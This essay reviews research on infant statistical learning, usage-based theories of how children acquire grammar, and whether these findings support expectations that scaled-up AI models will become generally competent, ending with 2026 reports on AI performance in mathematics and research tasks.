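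The near-zero average across all the studies is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Some of the studies deliberately set transitional probabilities against another clue, such as stress. Infants also sometimes listen longer to what is familiar and sometimes to what is new, so opposite preferences in two experiments can cancel out in the average even if both groups learned. Black and Bergmann suggest that natural speech is harder to process, which might keep infants interested in familiar words for longer. But an explanation that allows for either preference can fit almost any result, because researchers still cannot reliably predict which one infants will show. The plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a large multi-laboratory study, describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood.

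The evidence supports a small effect with synthetic speech. It's much less clear how well infants do this with the speech they normally hear.

### Tones, shapes and other animals

If infants could learn only from syllables, a nativist might attribute the ability to an inborn faculty for language. Researchers therefore repeated the experiment with other materials and other species. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) refers to dozens of confirmations, but they vary in strength.

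In 1999 Saffran and colleagues replaced each syllable with a musical tone, and 8-month-olds could still distinguish the three-tone "words" from sequences that crossed a boundary. John Hayes and Herbert Clark had already shown in 1970 that adults can segment a stream of artificial sounds after listening to it, and the 1996 infant study copied their method with syllables. Learning from tones remains well accepted, though later work on music suggests that expectations about melody depend on general principles of grouping as well as on statistics.

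In 2002 Natasha Kirkham and colleagues showed infants coloured shapes one at a time. The shapes came in fixed pairs, so the transitional probability was 1 within a pair and 1/3 between pairs. Infants of two, five and eight months who had grown bored with the sequence looked longer when the shapes appeared in random order. In 2011 Hermann Bulf and colleagues found the same with newborns, but only when there were two pairs to learn instead of three. The basic finding has held up, but researchers disagree about its explanation. In 2018 Lauren Slone and Scott Johnson reported that 8-month-olds seemed to remember sequences of shapes as chunks and not just as probabilities between neighbours.

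Grammar often links parts of a sentence that are not adjacent. In "is running", for example, "is" predicts "-ing" whatever the verb. In 2002 Rebecca Gómez tested whether people can learn such links, using artificial sentences in which the first word determined the third. Eighteen-month-olds learned the link when 24 different words could appear in the middle, but not when only three or 12 could, because a varied middle makes the fixed outer words stand out. Two years later Newport and Aslin found that adults could learn links between non-adjacent consonants or vowels, but not between non-adjacent syllables. People can learn non-adjacent links, then, but only under particular conditions that a mechanism simply recording all the statistics would not need.

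In 2001 Marc Hauser, Newport and Aslin played the speech stream to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and reported that they could distinguish words from part-words. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had fabricated data in a different paper on tamarins, which the journal had already retracted. The finding did not concern the 2001 study, but that study is weak evidence on its own. Work with other primates and other tasks now provides better support. In 2016 Laure Minier and colleagues found that baboons responded faster as they learned which position on a touchscreen would come next in repeated sequences of three. By contrast, Juan Toro and Josep Trobalón found in 2005 that rats could use how often syllables occurred together but showed no sign of using transitional probabilities.

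Many researchers took these results as evidence of a general mechanism, because the learning also occurred with tones and shapes, and in monkeys, which have no language. Frost, Armstrong and Christiansen (2019), in *Statistical Learning Research*, describe how readers then concluded that language acquisition no longer needed a nativist explanation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because similar behaviour with sounds and shapes could come from one mechanism or from several that work in similar ways. In 2015 Noam Siegelman and Frost found that adults who did well on an auditory task were not especially likely to do well on a visual one, which is hard to explain by a single mechanism.

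If monkeys are also capable of statistical learning, it cannot by itself explain why only humans learn a language. The emergentists attributed this difference to general changes in the primate brain, but the infant experiments do not test that explanation.

### Finding words in real speech

All the words in the 1996 experiment had three syllables. English words vary in length, and in 2004 the linguist Charles Yang showed that this difference matters. He ran a simple learning model on about 226,000 words of transcribed speech from adults to young children. The model calculated the transitional probability between each pair of neighbouring syllables and placed a word boundary wherever this was lower than the probabilities on either side.

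It found 23.3% of the words in the transcripts (its recall), and 41.6% of the words it proposed were real (its precision).

A one-syllable word has a boundary right before it and right after it, so the learner would have to find a low point at both places. But two neighbouring values cannot each be lower than the other, so the learner can never pick out a one-syllable word in the middle of an utterance. Most of the words children hear have one syllable, and in Yang's transcripts, about 85% of one-syllable words were followed by another.

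Yang proposed that children also know that a word has only one main stress. With this constraint, precision rose to 73.5% and recall to 71.2%. He regarded the constraint as part of an innate knowledge of language, so he concluded that statistical learning and innate knowledge work together. In running speech, however, short words like "the" often carry no stress, so the constraint may help real children less than these figures suggest.

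One answer is that Yang tested one way of using the statistics, not how much information the speech contains. In 2009 Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson built a program that searches for a set of words that explains a whole body of speech economically. When it also took into account that some words tend to follow others, it reached about 75% precision and 70% recall without any information about stress. This shows that the transcripts contain far more usable information than Yang's learner could extract. But the program went through the transcripts thousands of times, each word in them always had the same pronunciation, and the program's design favored small vocabularies.

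Another answer is that infants need transitional probabilities only to find their first few words. If most of those words begin with a stressed syllable, as English two-syllable words usually do, an infant can learn from them that stress signals the start of a word, rather than being born knowing it. Erik Thiessen and Saffran reported evidence for this in 2003. When stress and transitional probability indicated different word boundaries, English-learning infants of about seven months followed the probabilities, while nine-month-olds followed the stress.

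Infants' behaviour supports Yang on the main difficulty. In 2010 Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler found that infants could segment an artificial language whose words were all the same length, but not one that mixed words of two and three syllables. Bruna Pelucchi and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2009, when American 8-month-olds who heard natural Italian could distinguish words whose syllables always occurred together from words whose first syllable also appeared elsewhere. But the researchers had written the passages to contain these patterns, so the study shows that infants can use such information in natural speech, not that ordinary conversation supplies enough of it.

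### Patterns that apply to new syllables

Marcus had argued that simple recurrent networks cannot extend a rule to new items. In 1999 he and three colleagues pursued this objection by testing whether 7-month-old infants could learn a pattern and apply it to syllables they had never heard.

Sixteen infants listened to two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Half heard sentences with an ABA pattern, such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, and half heard an ABB pattern, such as *ga ti ti*. All the infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Because the syllables were new, the transitional probabilities between them were all zero, and the infants could not use them to tell the patterns apart. Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, for an average of 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for the familiar pattern.

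Two more experiments tested simpler explanations. The infants might have learned a sequence of sound features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate at the start of each syllable, so the researchers chose training syllables that gave no information about the features that mattered in the test. Infants still listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern, for 7.35 seconds compared with 5.6 for the familiar one. They might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so the last experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain one. All 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern.

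Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules containing variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They did not deny that infants also learn from statistics, and they left open whether the ability to learn rules was specific to language.

Connectionists replied within months. Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a simple recurrent network to report whether each syllable matched the one before, then trained it on the infants' sentences. The network extended the patterns to new syllables. They argued that infants, too, have heard sounds repeat for months before the experiment. Marcus answered that the training signal had supplied the crucial relation, since something outside the network had to decide which syllables were the same.

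Other modellers avoided that signal. Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes gave a recurrent network an extra layer that could adjust to new syllables during the test, while the connections that stored the pattern stayed fixed. Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale represented syllables as numbers, so that new ones resembled old ones. But Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley re-examined both networks in 2005 and concluded that neither had really learned the patterns. Marcus had the stronger case on the narrow question of what the networks of the time could do without help.

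### The failure to replicate

The infants' success, which both sides treated for 20 years as a fact that a theory had to explain, now looks doubtful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the original recordings. The infants listened to the unfamiliar pattern for 6.60 seconds and the familiar one for 6.52 seconds. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which counts as moderate evidence against an effect.

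The replication had flaws. One laboratory mistakenly played the test sentences in a fixed order, and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. The syllables were also synthetic English, which may have sounded strange to Dutch infants. But none of the four laboratories found a difference close to the original one.

A larger study makes these excuses harder to accept. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, with new recordings made for international use. They found no sign of rule learning, and strong evidence of no effect. Age, testing method and exposure to more than one language made no difference. Only one of the 31 groups of infants gave any evidence of learning. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, retested 86 of these infants six months later and found no evidence of rule learning at either age.

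Earlier reviews had been more positive. In 2019 Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues combined 63 experiments and found that infants preferred new patterns overall, especially when the material was meaningful to them. But Geambașu and colleagues note that the review also found signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. In the large replications, the analyses were planned in advance and the results were reported regardless of the outcome, so they deserve more weight on whether this particular task works.

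If infants show no preference between the test sentences, that does not show that they cannot learn rules, because an infant might learn the pattern and still have no preference. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of projects to replicate infant findings in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They conclude that some findings replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that larger samples cannot fix.

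The failure also does little to defend the networks of the 1990s against Marcus's argument, which depends only on people being able to extend patterns to new items at some age, as older children and adults clearly can. It does weaken the claim that infants have this ability before they have learned much language, which was the part most useful to nativists.

### Constraints and the comparison with language models

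Aslin and Saffran, who helped begin this work, are now more explicit that statistical learning needs constraints, either evolved or learned. In *Statistical learning* (2025), they say this is because any input contains an unlimited number of statistics. A learner could count how often every third syllable rhymes, for example, but that would not be useful.

On their account, some of the constraints come from earlier learning. An infant who hears speech as syllables can track which syllables go together. Once the infant has found some words this way, it can track which words go together and so begin to learn about grammar. Learners also tend to apply a pattern narrowly after hearing only a few examples of it, and more broadly after hearing many different ones. Plunkett and Marchman's network behaved similarly when its vocabulary of verbs grew.

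Aslin and Saffran also doubt that statistical learning is a single module in the brain. Studies have found signs of it in many regions, so the two researchers suggest that it may reflect something as basic as connections between neurons strengthening with use. This fits the emergentist preference for general mechanisms, but it also makes the term "statistical learning" less informative. Frost and colleagues report that a panel at a 2017 conference could not agree on a definition, and that some participants thought all learning was statistical learning.

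AI influenced the field from the start, rather than the other way around. Aslin and Saffran say they borrowed the field's name from *Statistical Language Learning*, a textbook by the computer scientist Eugene Charniak. Engineers were already using statistics to process language when the infant experiments began.

Their review makes one direct comparison with current AI: "Much as contemporary large language models learn from every encounter, so do infants." The comparison is loose, because developers usually fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations as an infant does. In a note on their reading list, the two psychologists point out that language models train on far more sentences than any infant hears. They do not suggest that the infant experiments gave anyone reason to expect larger models to become generally competent.

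## Records of children's speech: the usage-based account of grammar

The infant experiments took place in laboratories and mostly concerned finding words, so they did not explain how children get from words to grammar at home. The fullest explanation came from usage-based linguistics, the view that speakers build a grammar from the utterances they hear and produce. Its best-known advocates include the linguists Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg and the psychologist Michael Tomasello.

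This approach has direct ties to emergentism. In *The Constructicon*, Diessel lists *Rethinking Innateness* among the approach's roots. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024), Goldberg names Bates, Elman and Tomasello among the colleagues whose work led her to take the statistics of language more seriously.

### Constructions and frequency

Traditional grammars separate a dictionary of words from the rules for combining them. Chomsky's later theory has no special rules for patterns such as the passive, and derives every sentence from a few general operations. Usage-based linguists instead describe the whole of a language as constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function.

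| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Word | "banana" |
| Fixed idiom | "kick the bucket" |
| Frame with open slots | "the bigger they come, the harder they fall" |
| Pattern with no fixed words | "she baked him a cake" |

Even the most abstract patterns have meanings. "She baked him a cake" implies that she meant to give it to him, although "bake" has nothing to do with giving. Goldberg points out that "give" is the main verb in about half of all sentences with this pattern, and argues that the pattern has taken on the meaning of its most common verb.

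Bybee distinguished two effects of frequency. First, speakers store a phrase as a unit if they use it often enough. In 1999 Bybee and Joanne Scheibman found that Americans shorten "don't" most in very common phrases, so that "I don't know" becomes "I dunno". Second, a pattern becomes easier to extend to new words when it occurs with many different words, as the regular past tense did in Plunkett and Marchman's network.

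Children also seem to store phrases. In 2008 Colin Bannard and Danielle Matthews asked young children to repeat short phrases, and the children repeated common ones such as "a drink of milk" more fluently than similar but rarer ones such as "a drink of tea".

### From a fixed phrase to a general pattern

A two-year-old English girl whom researchers call Annie said "I can't see it" in a recording. According to the usage-based account, a child like Annie first learns a phrase such as "I can't do it" as a whole, because it gets her help. She may not know that "can't" is a separate word.

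She then learns "I can't reach it" and "I can't open it". Part of the phrase stays the same, and the part that varies always names an action. This gives her a frame with a slot, "I can't ACTION it". She knows "see" from other phrases, so she can put it in the slot and say "I can't see it", which she has never heard.

Meanwhile she has been building other frames, such as "don't ACTION it" and "I want to ACTION it". Many of the same words fit all of them. Eventually she connects the frames and treats those words as a single category, verbs. She can then take a new verb she hears in one frame and use it in the others, and she can form sentences that match none of her early frames, such as "Why can't Daddy see it?"

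Annie's use of "just" changed in a similar way. At two she nearly always put it at the start of an utterance, but by three she could say "She does just like it like that".

The last step is the least well explained. Usage-based linguists attribute it to analogy and categorisation, but they don't specify how similar two frames must be before a child merges them. Nativists can reply that children find the category so reliably because they are born expecting it.

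### What children and their mothers say

In 1992, Tomasello published a diary of his daughter's speech during her second year. She used 162 verbs and similar words, almost half of them in only one type of sentence. She used "cut" only in the frame "cut ___", but she used "draw" in several, including "draw ___ on ___" and "draw ___ for ___". The best predictor of how she would use a verb on a given day was how she had recently used that verb, not how she was using other verbs. Tomasello concluded that each verb begins as an island with its own small grammar.

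Tomasello kept the diary himself, and it covered only one child. *Presenting the Diary Method*, a chapter in a 2009 study by Letitia Naigles and colleagues, describes a broader check, in which the mothers of eight children wrote down the first ten uses of each of 34 verbs. The study found those early uses more flexible than Tomasello's hypothesis would suggest.

The speech that children hear is repetitive too. *A construction based analysis of child directed speech* (Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello, 2003) examined how 12 English-speaking mothers talked to their children. Only about 15% of the mothers' utterances had subject–verb–object form. Most of the others were questions, commands, fragments or sentences built around "is". Just over half began with one of 52 short frames, such as "Are you ...", "Let's ..." and "What did ...", and 45% began with one of only 17 words. The children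 used many of the same frames, sometimes at rates that closely followed their own mother's.

English relies heavily on word order, so its sentences might be unusually alike at the start. Stoll, Abbot-Smith and Lieven, in *Lexically Restricted Utterances in Russian, German, and English Child-Directed Speech*, therefore compared English-speaking mothers with mothers who spoke German or Russian, which allow freer word order. Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey (2011), in *Form and function in Irish child directed speech*, describe the findings as similar.

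Repeated frames give a child plenty of phrases to compare. But the mothers also repeat themselves, and they certainly have an abstract grammar, so repetitive speech alone can't show that a child lacks one.

### Tracing new utterances back to old ones

Researchers developed the traceback method to measure how far a child's new utterances depend on earlier ones. Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello (2009), in *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances*, recorded four children for about five hours a week, starting at their second birthday and continuing for six weeks. They took each different multiword utterance from the last two hours and searched the earlier recordings for its possible sources:

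- If the child had already said the whole utterance, it counted as an exact match.
- Otherwise, the researchers looked for a frame that the child had used with something else in the slot. They also looked for the new word or phrase that filled it.
- The new filler had to have the same broad kind of meaning as the old ones, such as a thing, an action or a place.
- Each substitution counted as one operation, as did adding a unit such as "Mummy" at either end.
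- If several routes led to the utterance, the researchers used the longest frames and the fewest operations.

Annie had never said "I can't see it" in the earlier recordings. But she had used "I can't ACTION it" 17 times, with words such as "do", "reach" and "open" in the ACTION slot, and she had said "see" 47 times. One substitution therefore produced the new utterance. Another child, a boy called Brian, later said "No press the yellow one", which needed two substitutions, "press" and "yellow one", in the frame "No ACTION the THING".

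The researchers could trace 85% of the four children's utterances at age two, and 70% were exact matches or needed only one operation. The second figure was 58% for Eleanor, whose utterances were longest on average. Most slots were for things, and a single noun or pronoun usually filled them. Slots for actions were more common in the children who spoke in longer utterances.

These percentages depend heavily on the method's rules. Lieven, Behrens and colleagues first tried the method in *Early syntactic creativity* (2003), using 295 multiword utterances that one child produced in a single hour. They allowed five operations, including inserting and rearranging material, and ignored meaning. Every utterance could then count as a success, so the result revealed little about the child.

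In 2005 Ewa Dąbrowska and Lieven cut the operations to two and required meanings to match. They studied only questions, and they searched the parents' speech as well as the child's. When they left out the parents' speech and accepted a single earlier example, successes fell by 15%. Requiring two earlier examples reduced them by another 12%, leaving 62% of the new questions traceable. Lieven and colleagues estimate that they recorded only 7–10% of what the children said, so some failures probably had unrecorded sources.

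A bigger problem is the lack of a good adult comparison. The mother in the 2003 study needed more operations than her child, but her utterances were longer and her vocabulary larger, and the researchers corrected for neither. The method also can't show how a child produced an utterance, as Lieven and colleagues acknowledge. Annie had said "Where's Mummy?" before, so she could have repeated it from memory, but she could also have filled the frame "Where's THING?" or applied an abstract rule for questions.

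A more informative method is to build a grammar from a child's earlier speech and test it on later speech. Bannard, Lieven and Tomasello did this in 2009 with two children. When the children were two, a grammar made of particular phrases and frames covered their utterances well. Adding a general noun category improved it, but adding a verb category made little difference. When they were three, adding both categories improved it markedly. This fits the gradual path that usage-based linguists describe, though the evidence comes from only two children.

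### A statistical test of "a" and "the"

Determiners such as "a" and "the" became the main point of dispute because either can go with almost any singular countable noun. In young children's speech, only 20–40% of the nouns that occur with "a" or "the" occur with both. Usage-based researchers took this as a sign that children learn "a" and "the" in separate phrases.

In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language* (2013), the linguist Charles Yang, who had earlier shown how badly a simple statistical learner finds words in real speech, asked what share of nouns would appear with both "a" and "the" if a speaker combined articles and nouns freely. The share is only 25% in the Brown Corpus, a collection of published American prose, even though professional writers presumably know how to use "the".

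The figure is low partly because most nouns are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A noun that occurs once cannot appear with both determiners. Nouns also have favourites for reasons unrelated to grammar. People say "the bathroom" more than "a bathroom", but "a bath" more than "the bath". On average, a noun's favourite is 2.5 times as common as the alternative, so a noun that occurs *n* times appears with both determiners with this probability:

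$$1-(5/7)^n-(2/7)^n$$

This gives 0 for one use, 41% for two and 81% for five, even for a speaker with a perfect grammar.

Yang extended the calculation to a sample of *S* determiner–noun pairs containing *N* different nouns. If *d* is the share of uses with the favourite determiner, the *r*-th most common noun has probability $p_r$ of occurring in any one pair and probability $E_r$ of appearing with both determiners:

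$$p_r=\frac{1}{r\,(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N)}$$

$$E_r=1-(1-d\,p_r)^S-(1-(1-d)\,p_r)^S+(1-p_r)^S$$

The two subtracted terms are the probability that the noun never occurs with one determiner and the probability that it never occurs with the other. Both include the cases in which the noun never occurs at all, so the last term adds the probability of those cases back once. The expected overlap is the average of $E_r$ over all the nouns.

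The prediction very closely matched nine samples of children's speech and the Brown Corpus, with an agreement of 0.977 on a scale where 1 means identical values. Yang also simulated a learner that only repeated determiner–noun pairs from 1.1 million utterances addressed to children, and it produced too little overlap to match any child. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who had learned about 125 signs, also produced too little overlap when Yang tested his sign combinations against the same kind of prediction. Yang concluded that children combine words by a general rule from the start.

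Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They pointed out that few usage-based researchers think two-year-olds only repeat memorised pairs. The theory predicts that children will use the same words less flexibly than adults do. To test this, they compared 12 British children with their mothers, using recordings made over a year from when the children were about two. For each child and mother, they compared the same nouns and the same number of uses of each noun.

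While the children were using their first 50 nouns with "a" or "the", their overlap was 34%, compared with 49% for their mothers. A second analysis covered nouns that a child used both early and later. On these nouns, the children's overlap rose from 37% to 50%, while the mothers' stayed at 51%.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, also examined the same 12 families. The children's overlap over the year was 25.1%, against an expected 24.2%, and the mothers' was 30.1%, against an expected 32.0%. Neither group's overlap differed statistically significantly from the expected figure. The two linguists attribute the mothers' higher overlap to their talking more, since they used each noun 6.2 times on average and the children 4.2. This explains the raw difference between mothers and children, but not the difference that Pine and colleagues found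 after equalising the number of uses.

Another weakness of the 2026 test is that it uses the child's own speech to estimate how strongly nouns favour one determiner. A child who had memorised "the bathroom" would show a strong preference, which would lower the expected overlap. The children's preferences were about as strong as those in a billion words of adult English, so memorised phrases probably did not distort the result much. But pooling a whole year of speech can hide a less flexible period at the beginning.

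Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024), in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, tried to date the change. They followed 64 American children and counted a child as productive after it had used two different nouns with both determiners. The children produced their first determiner at about 22 months and met this standard at about 30 months. Most had used at least two nouns twice in an earlier session without meeting it, and the researchers took this as evidence that they were not yet productive. Yang's reasoning weakens this inference, because a speaker with a perfect grammar who used two nouns exactly twice each would meet the standard only about one time in six ($0.41^2\approx0.17$).

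The 2026 paper also tested whether children choose the determiner that suits the conversation. When a mother asked "Have you ever had an itch?", her child answered "That's the itch over there", where "an itch" would have been odd. When children repeated a noun their mothers had used, they changed the determiner 22.6% of the time, close to the 21.5% for adults talking to each other. This suggests that children learn what determiners are for as well as where to put them, though an average can't prove that each choice was right.

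Yang has shown that low overlap is poor evidence for memorised phrases, but the controlled comparisons still suggest that children become more flexible with experience. It is also difficult to use determiners to distinguish the theories, because usage-based linguists expect children to start putting new nouns into the slot after a determiner early.

### The harder case of new verbs

Verbs provide a better test of the theories. In 1998 Tomasello and Patricia Brooks taught young children an invented verb in sentences such as "The sock is tamming", then showed them a dog making something "tam" and asked what the dog was doing. Children aged two and two and a half rarely answered with a sentence like "He's tamming the car". But they readily produced such sentences with another invented verb if they had heard it used with an object. Children even younger than this freely used new nouns in new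 sentences.

The psychologist Cynthia Fisher objected in *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition* (2002) that a child who has a category of verbs might still reasonably be cautious with a new verb, because verbs differ in the sentences they allow. In 2006 Fisher and colleagues found that 21-month-olds who heard a sentence like "The duck is gorping the bunny" looked at the scene where the duck was acting on the bunny. In 2008 Miriam Dittmar and colleagues found that German children of this age succeeded only after hearing similar sentences with familiar verbs. Children apparently understand something general about word order before they can use it reliably, but the knowledge is fragile.

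### Learning what not to say

Children sometimes extend patterns too far, as in "Don't giggle me". Adults seldom correct such errors, so the logical problem of language acquisition arises again. Goldberg's answer is statistical pre-emption. If learners regularly hear one form where another would have expressed the same meaning, they infer that speakers avoid the second form.

A child might expect to hear "The magician disappeared the rabbit". Instead, people say that the magician made the rabbit disappear. The evidence against the shorter form depends on this probability:

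$$P(\text{“made it disappear”}\mid\text{the speaker means that someone caused it to disappear})$$

The evidence is strong if the probability is close to 1 and the child has heard many examples.

Pre-emption avoids the fault that Marcus found in his network, which became less likely to predict "John blickets Mary" after training on "John blickets Susan". Under pre-emption, the absence of a form counts as evidence against it only when speakers had an occasion to use it and chose something else. "Susan" and "Mary" refer to different people, so a speaker who says "Susan" is not using it as a substitute for "Mary".

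In Goldberg's account, constructions compete when a person speaks and change when the person hears something other than what they expected. This is close to Elman's idea that children learn from failed predictions, but Goldberg's predictions also include how someone will express a particular meaning.

Brooks and Tomasello tested pre-emption in 1999 with children between about two and a half and seven. They taught the children invented verbs, and some children also heard an alternative such as "He's making the car tam". When a question encouraged them to say "He's tamming the car", children of about four and a half and older did so less often if they had heard the alternative. Hearing it made no difference to the youngest group. This fits the timing of real errors, which children make for some time before they stop.

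Children might also learn that a familiar verb belongs in the sentences where they usually hear it, an effect called entrenchment. In another 1999 study, Brooks and colleagues found that children misused familiar verbs such as "disappear" less often than rarer ones with similar meanings, such as "vanish". Pre-emption predicts the same result, because children also have more chances to hear the alternative when a verb is common. In 2018 Ben Ambridge and colleagues combined several studies and found evidence of both effects, but had trouble separating them.

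Yang objected in 2015 that the alternatives can be too rare for children to learn from. English speakers don't say "the asleep cat", and a child could learn this through pre-emption, by hearing "the cat that's asleep" instead. Yang searched speech addressed to children and argued that it contained too few such phrases. He suggested that children might instead notice that "asleep" behaves like "here" or "out", which don't go before nouns either. This explanation also has children learning the restriction from what they hear. Goldberg and Jeremy Boyd disputed Yang's analysis. Pre-emption is more convincing where the alternative is common, as with "make it disappear".

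### Reading intentions

In *The usage-based theory of language acquisition*, a handbook chapter, Tomasello describes two sets of skills that children use to learn a language. Pattern-finding includes categorisation, analogy and keeping track of which words occur where. Intention-reading means working out what other people mean to do or communicate, and it includes joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know that they are doing so. Tomasello does not think that children could learn a language from patterns in strings of words alone.

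A construction has a function as well as a form, so children have to read intentions as well as find patterns. To learn when to say "I can't do it", a child has to recognise that people say it to explain a failure or get help. Pre-emption also depends on reading intentions, because hearing "made it disappear" is evidence against "disappeared it" only if the child knows what the speaker meant.

Tomasello, Randi Strosberg and Nameera Akhtar showed in 1996 that children use such clues to learn words. An adult said "Let's find the toma", then looked in several containers. She frowned at each object she found and put it back, until she found one that made her smile. Eighteen-month-olds learned "toma" as the name of that object. If they had linked the word with the next thing they saw, they would have chosen one of the rejected objects.

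Tomasello thinks these social skills set humans apart, since other primates can also find patterns. He revised the details after experiments suggested that chimpanzees understand some of what others want and see. In 2005 he and his colleagues argued that the human difference lies in sharing intentions, including the wish to attend to something together. This explanation of Nim's limits differs from Yang's. Nim signed mostly to get things, and may have had little interest in sharing attention to them.

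On the usage-based account of grammar, a network trained only on text lacks half of what a child uses to learn language. A reader could therefore accept the account without expecting such a network to learn as children do.

The evidence that children learn language by reading intentions is stronger for words than for grammar. In 1998 Malinda Carpenter and colleagues followed 24 infants from 9 to 15 months and found that those who spent more time in joint attention with their mothers tended to learn words sooner. But children don't seem to need much speech directed at them. In 2020 Marisa Casillas and colleagues reported that young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico heard less than four minutes of it an hour, yet started combining words at about the usual age. They may learn by following what other people do and say to one another, which would still involve reading intentions, but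 the recordings can't show whether they learn this way.

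## The argument: from learnable language to general competence

A network that learns only from text lacks much of what children use to learn language on the usage-based account, but it might still become competent in another way. Optimism about scaling depends on that possibility. The argument for it from the emergentists' claims about children has five steps, and the researchers of the 1990s supplied only some of them.

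| Step | What the emergentists held in the 1990s |
|---|---|
| 1. A learner can acquire language without inborn grammar | Asserted, for children |
| 2. Predicting rich data is a sufficient training signal | Suggested, for grammar |
| 3. The same kind of learner can master other domains | Suggested, but they denied that any one learner could master everything |
| 4. Competence keeps growing with size and data | Mostly silent, with hints in both directions |
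| 5. The scale required is within reach | Silent |

### What the emergentists claimed

Bates and colleagues denied that genes supply knowledge of grammar, but they wrote that the answer was "not in" on whether a system that isn't specially built for language could learn one. They thought simulations and the recovery of brain-injured children suggested that it could, but didn't settle the question.

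The emergentists described Elman's work on agreement as one of several "learnability proofs of a sort". But they added that not every network could learn agreement, and Elman did not think prediction was a language learner's main goal. The emergentists had therefore suggested only that prediction can teach some grammar under the right conditions, not that prediction is enough.

Bates and colleagues also argued against inborn knowledge of physics and social reasoning, which other psychologists had proposed. Yet in the same 1998 paper they wrote, "There is no device that can learn and do everything." They meant that a general learner need not be a universal one, because a network's architecture has to suit its problem. They pointed to researchers who used simulated evolution to search for the best architecture for each class of problems. A reader would therefore have expected the same learning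 method to be used in many different networks.

In the paper, size is mainly a minimum requirement, since some knowledge needs a network with enough units and layers, much as some programs need a powerful enough computer. Bates and colleagues came closest to scaling optimism when they suggested that uniquely human abilities might be a by-product of a general increase in "computing power", though they distanced themselves from theories that explain everything by brain size. Elman (1993) wrote that a network sometimes has to "start big", with the full range of data from the beginning. Neither remark implies that competence keeps growing as networks and datasets grow.

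Bates and Elman did not estimate how much computation general competence would take. They offered neural networks as a metaphor for the mind, with "current and no doubt future limitations". Others, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, made forecasts based on the brain's computing power.

A five-step argument succeeds only if every step holds. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a chance of $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

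Emergentists made the first step as a claim about children, but the argument requires it to be true of machines. A machine can read far more text than a child hears, so a nativist about children can accept that a machine learns language without inborn grammar. In that sense, the argument for scaling doesn't depend on emergentism.

### One learner for many domains

The remark about devices that learn everything is mathematically true. In 1996 David Wolpert proved what is now called a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a learner has seen some examples and has to label a new item "yes" or "no". Exactly half of the possible rules that fit the examples label the new item "yes". If every rule is equally likely, any guess is right half the time, however large the network.

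The best reply is that real problems aren't an even sample of all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern, and people rarely care about those. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that data from very different domains tend to have simple patterns, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns too. A single learner could then be useless on most possible problems and still be good at most real ones.

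The transformer makes this reply more convincing, because a proof, a computer program and a series of mouse clicks are all sequences, and one architecture can learn to continue any of them. A transformer does have built-in structure, but Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues said the dispute was over how rich and domain-specific the inborn structure is, and a transformer's is fairly sparse and not specific to language. The emergentists were right that architecture matters, but they seem to have overestimated how many different architectures would be needed.

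### Mathematics and research work in 2026

Results in mathematics are now the best evidence that this kind of learner can go beyond language. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups by its third day.

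The gains extend to other fields. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Results are weaker where nobody can say in advance exactly what a good answer looks like. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of them. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called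 for judgement. They could suggest promising lines of research but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, one of the leading models included too much information, although it had many examples to follow.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

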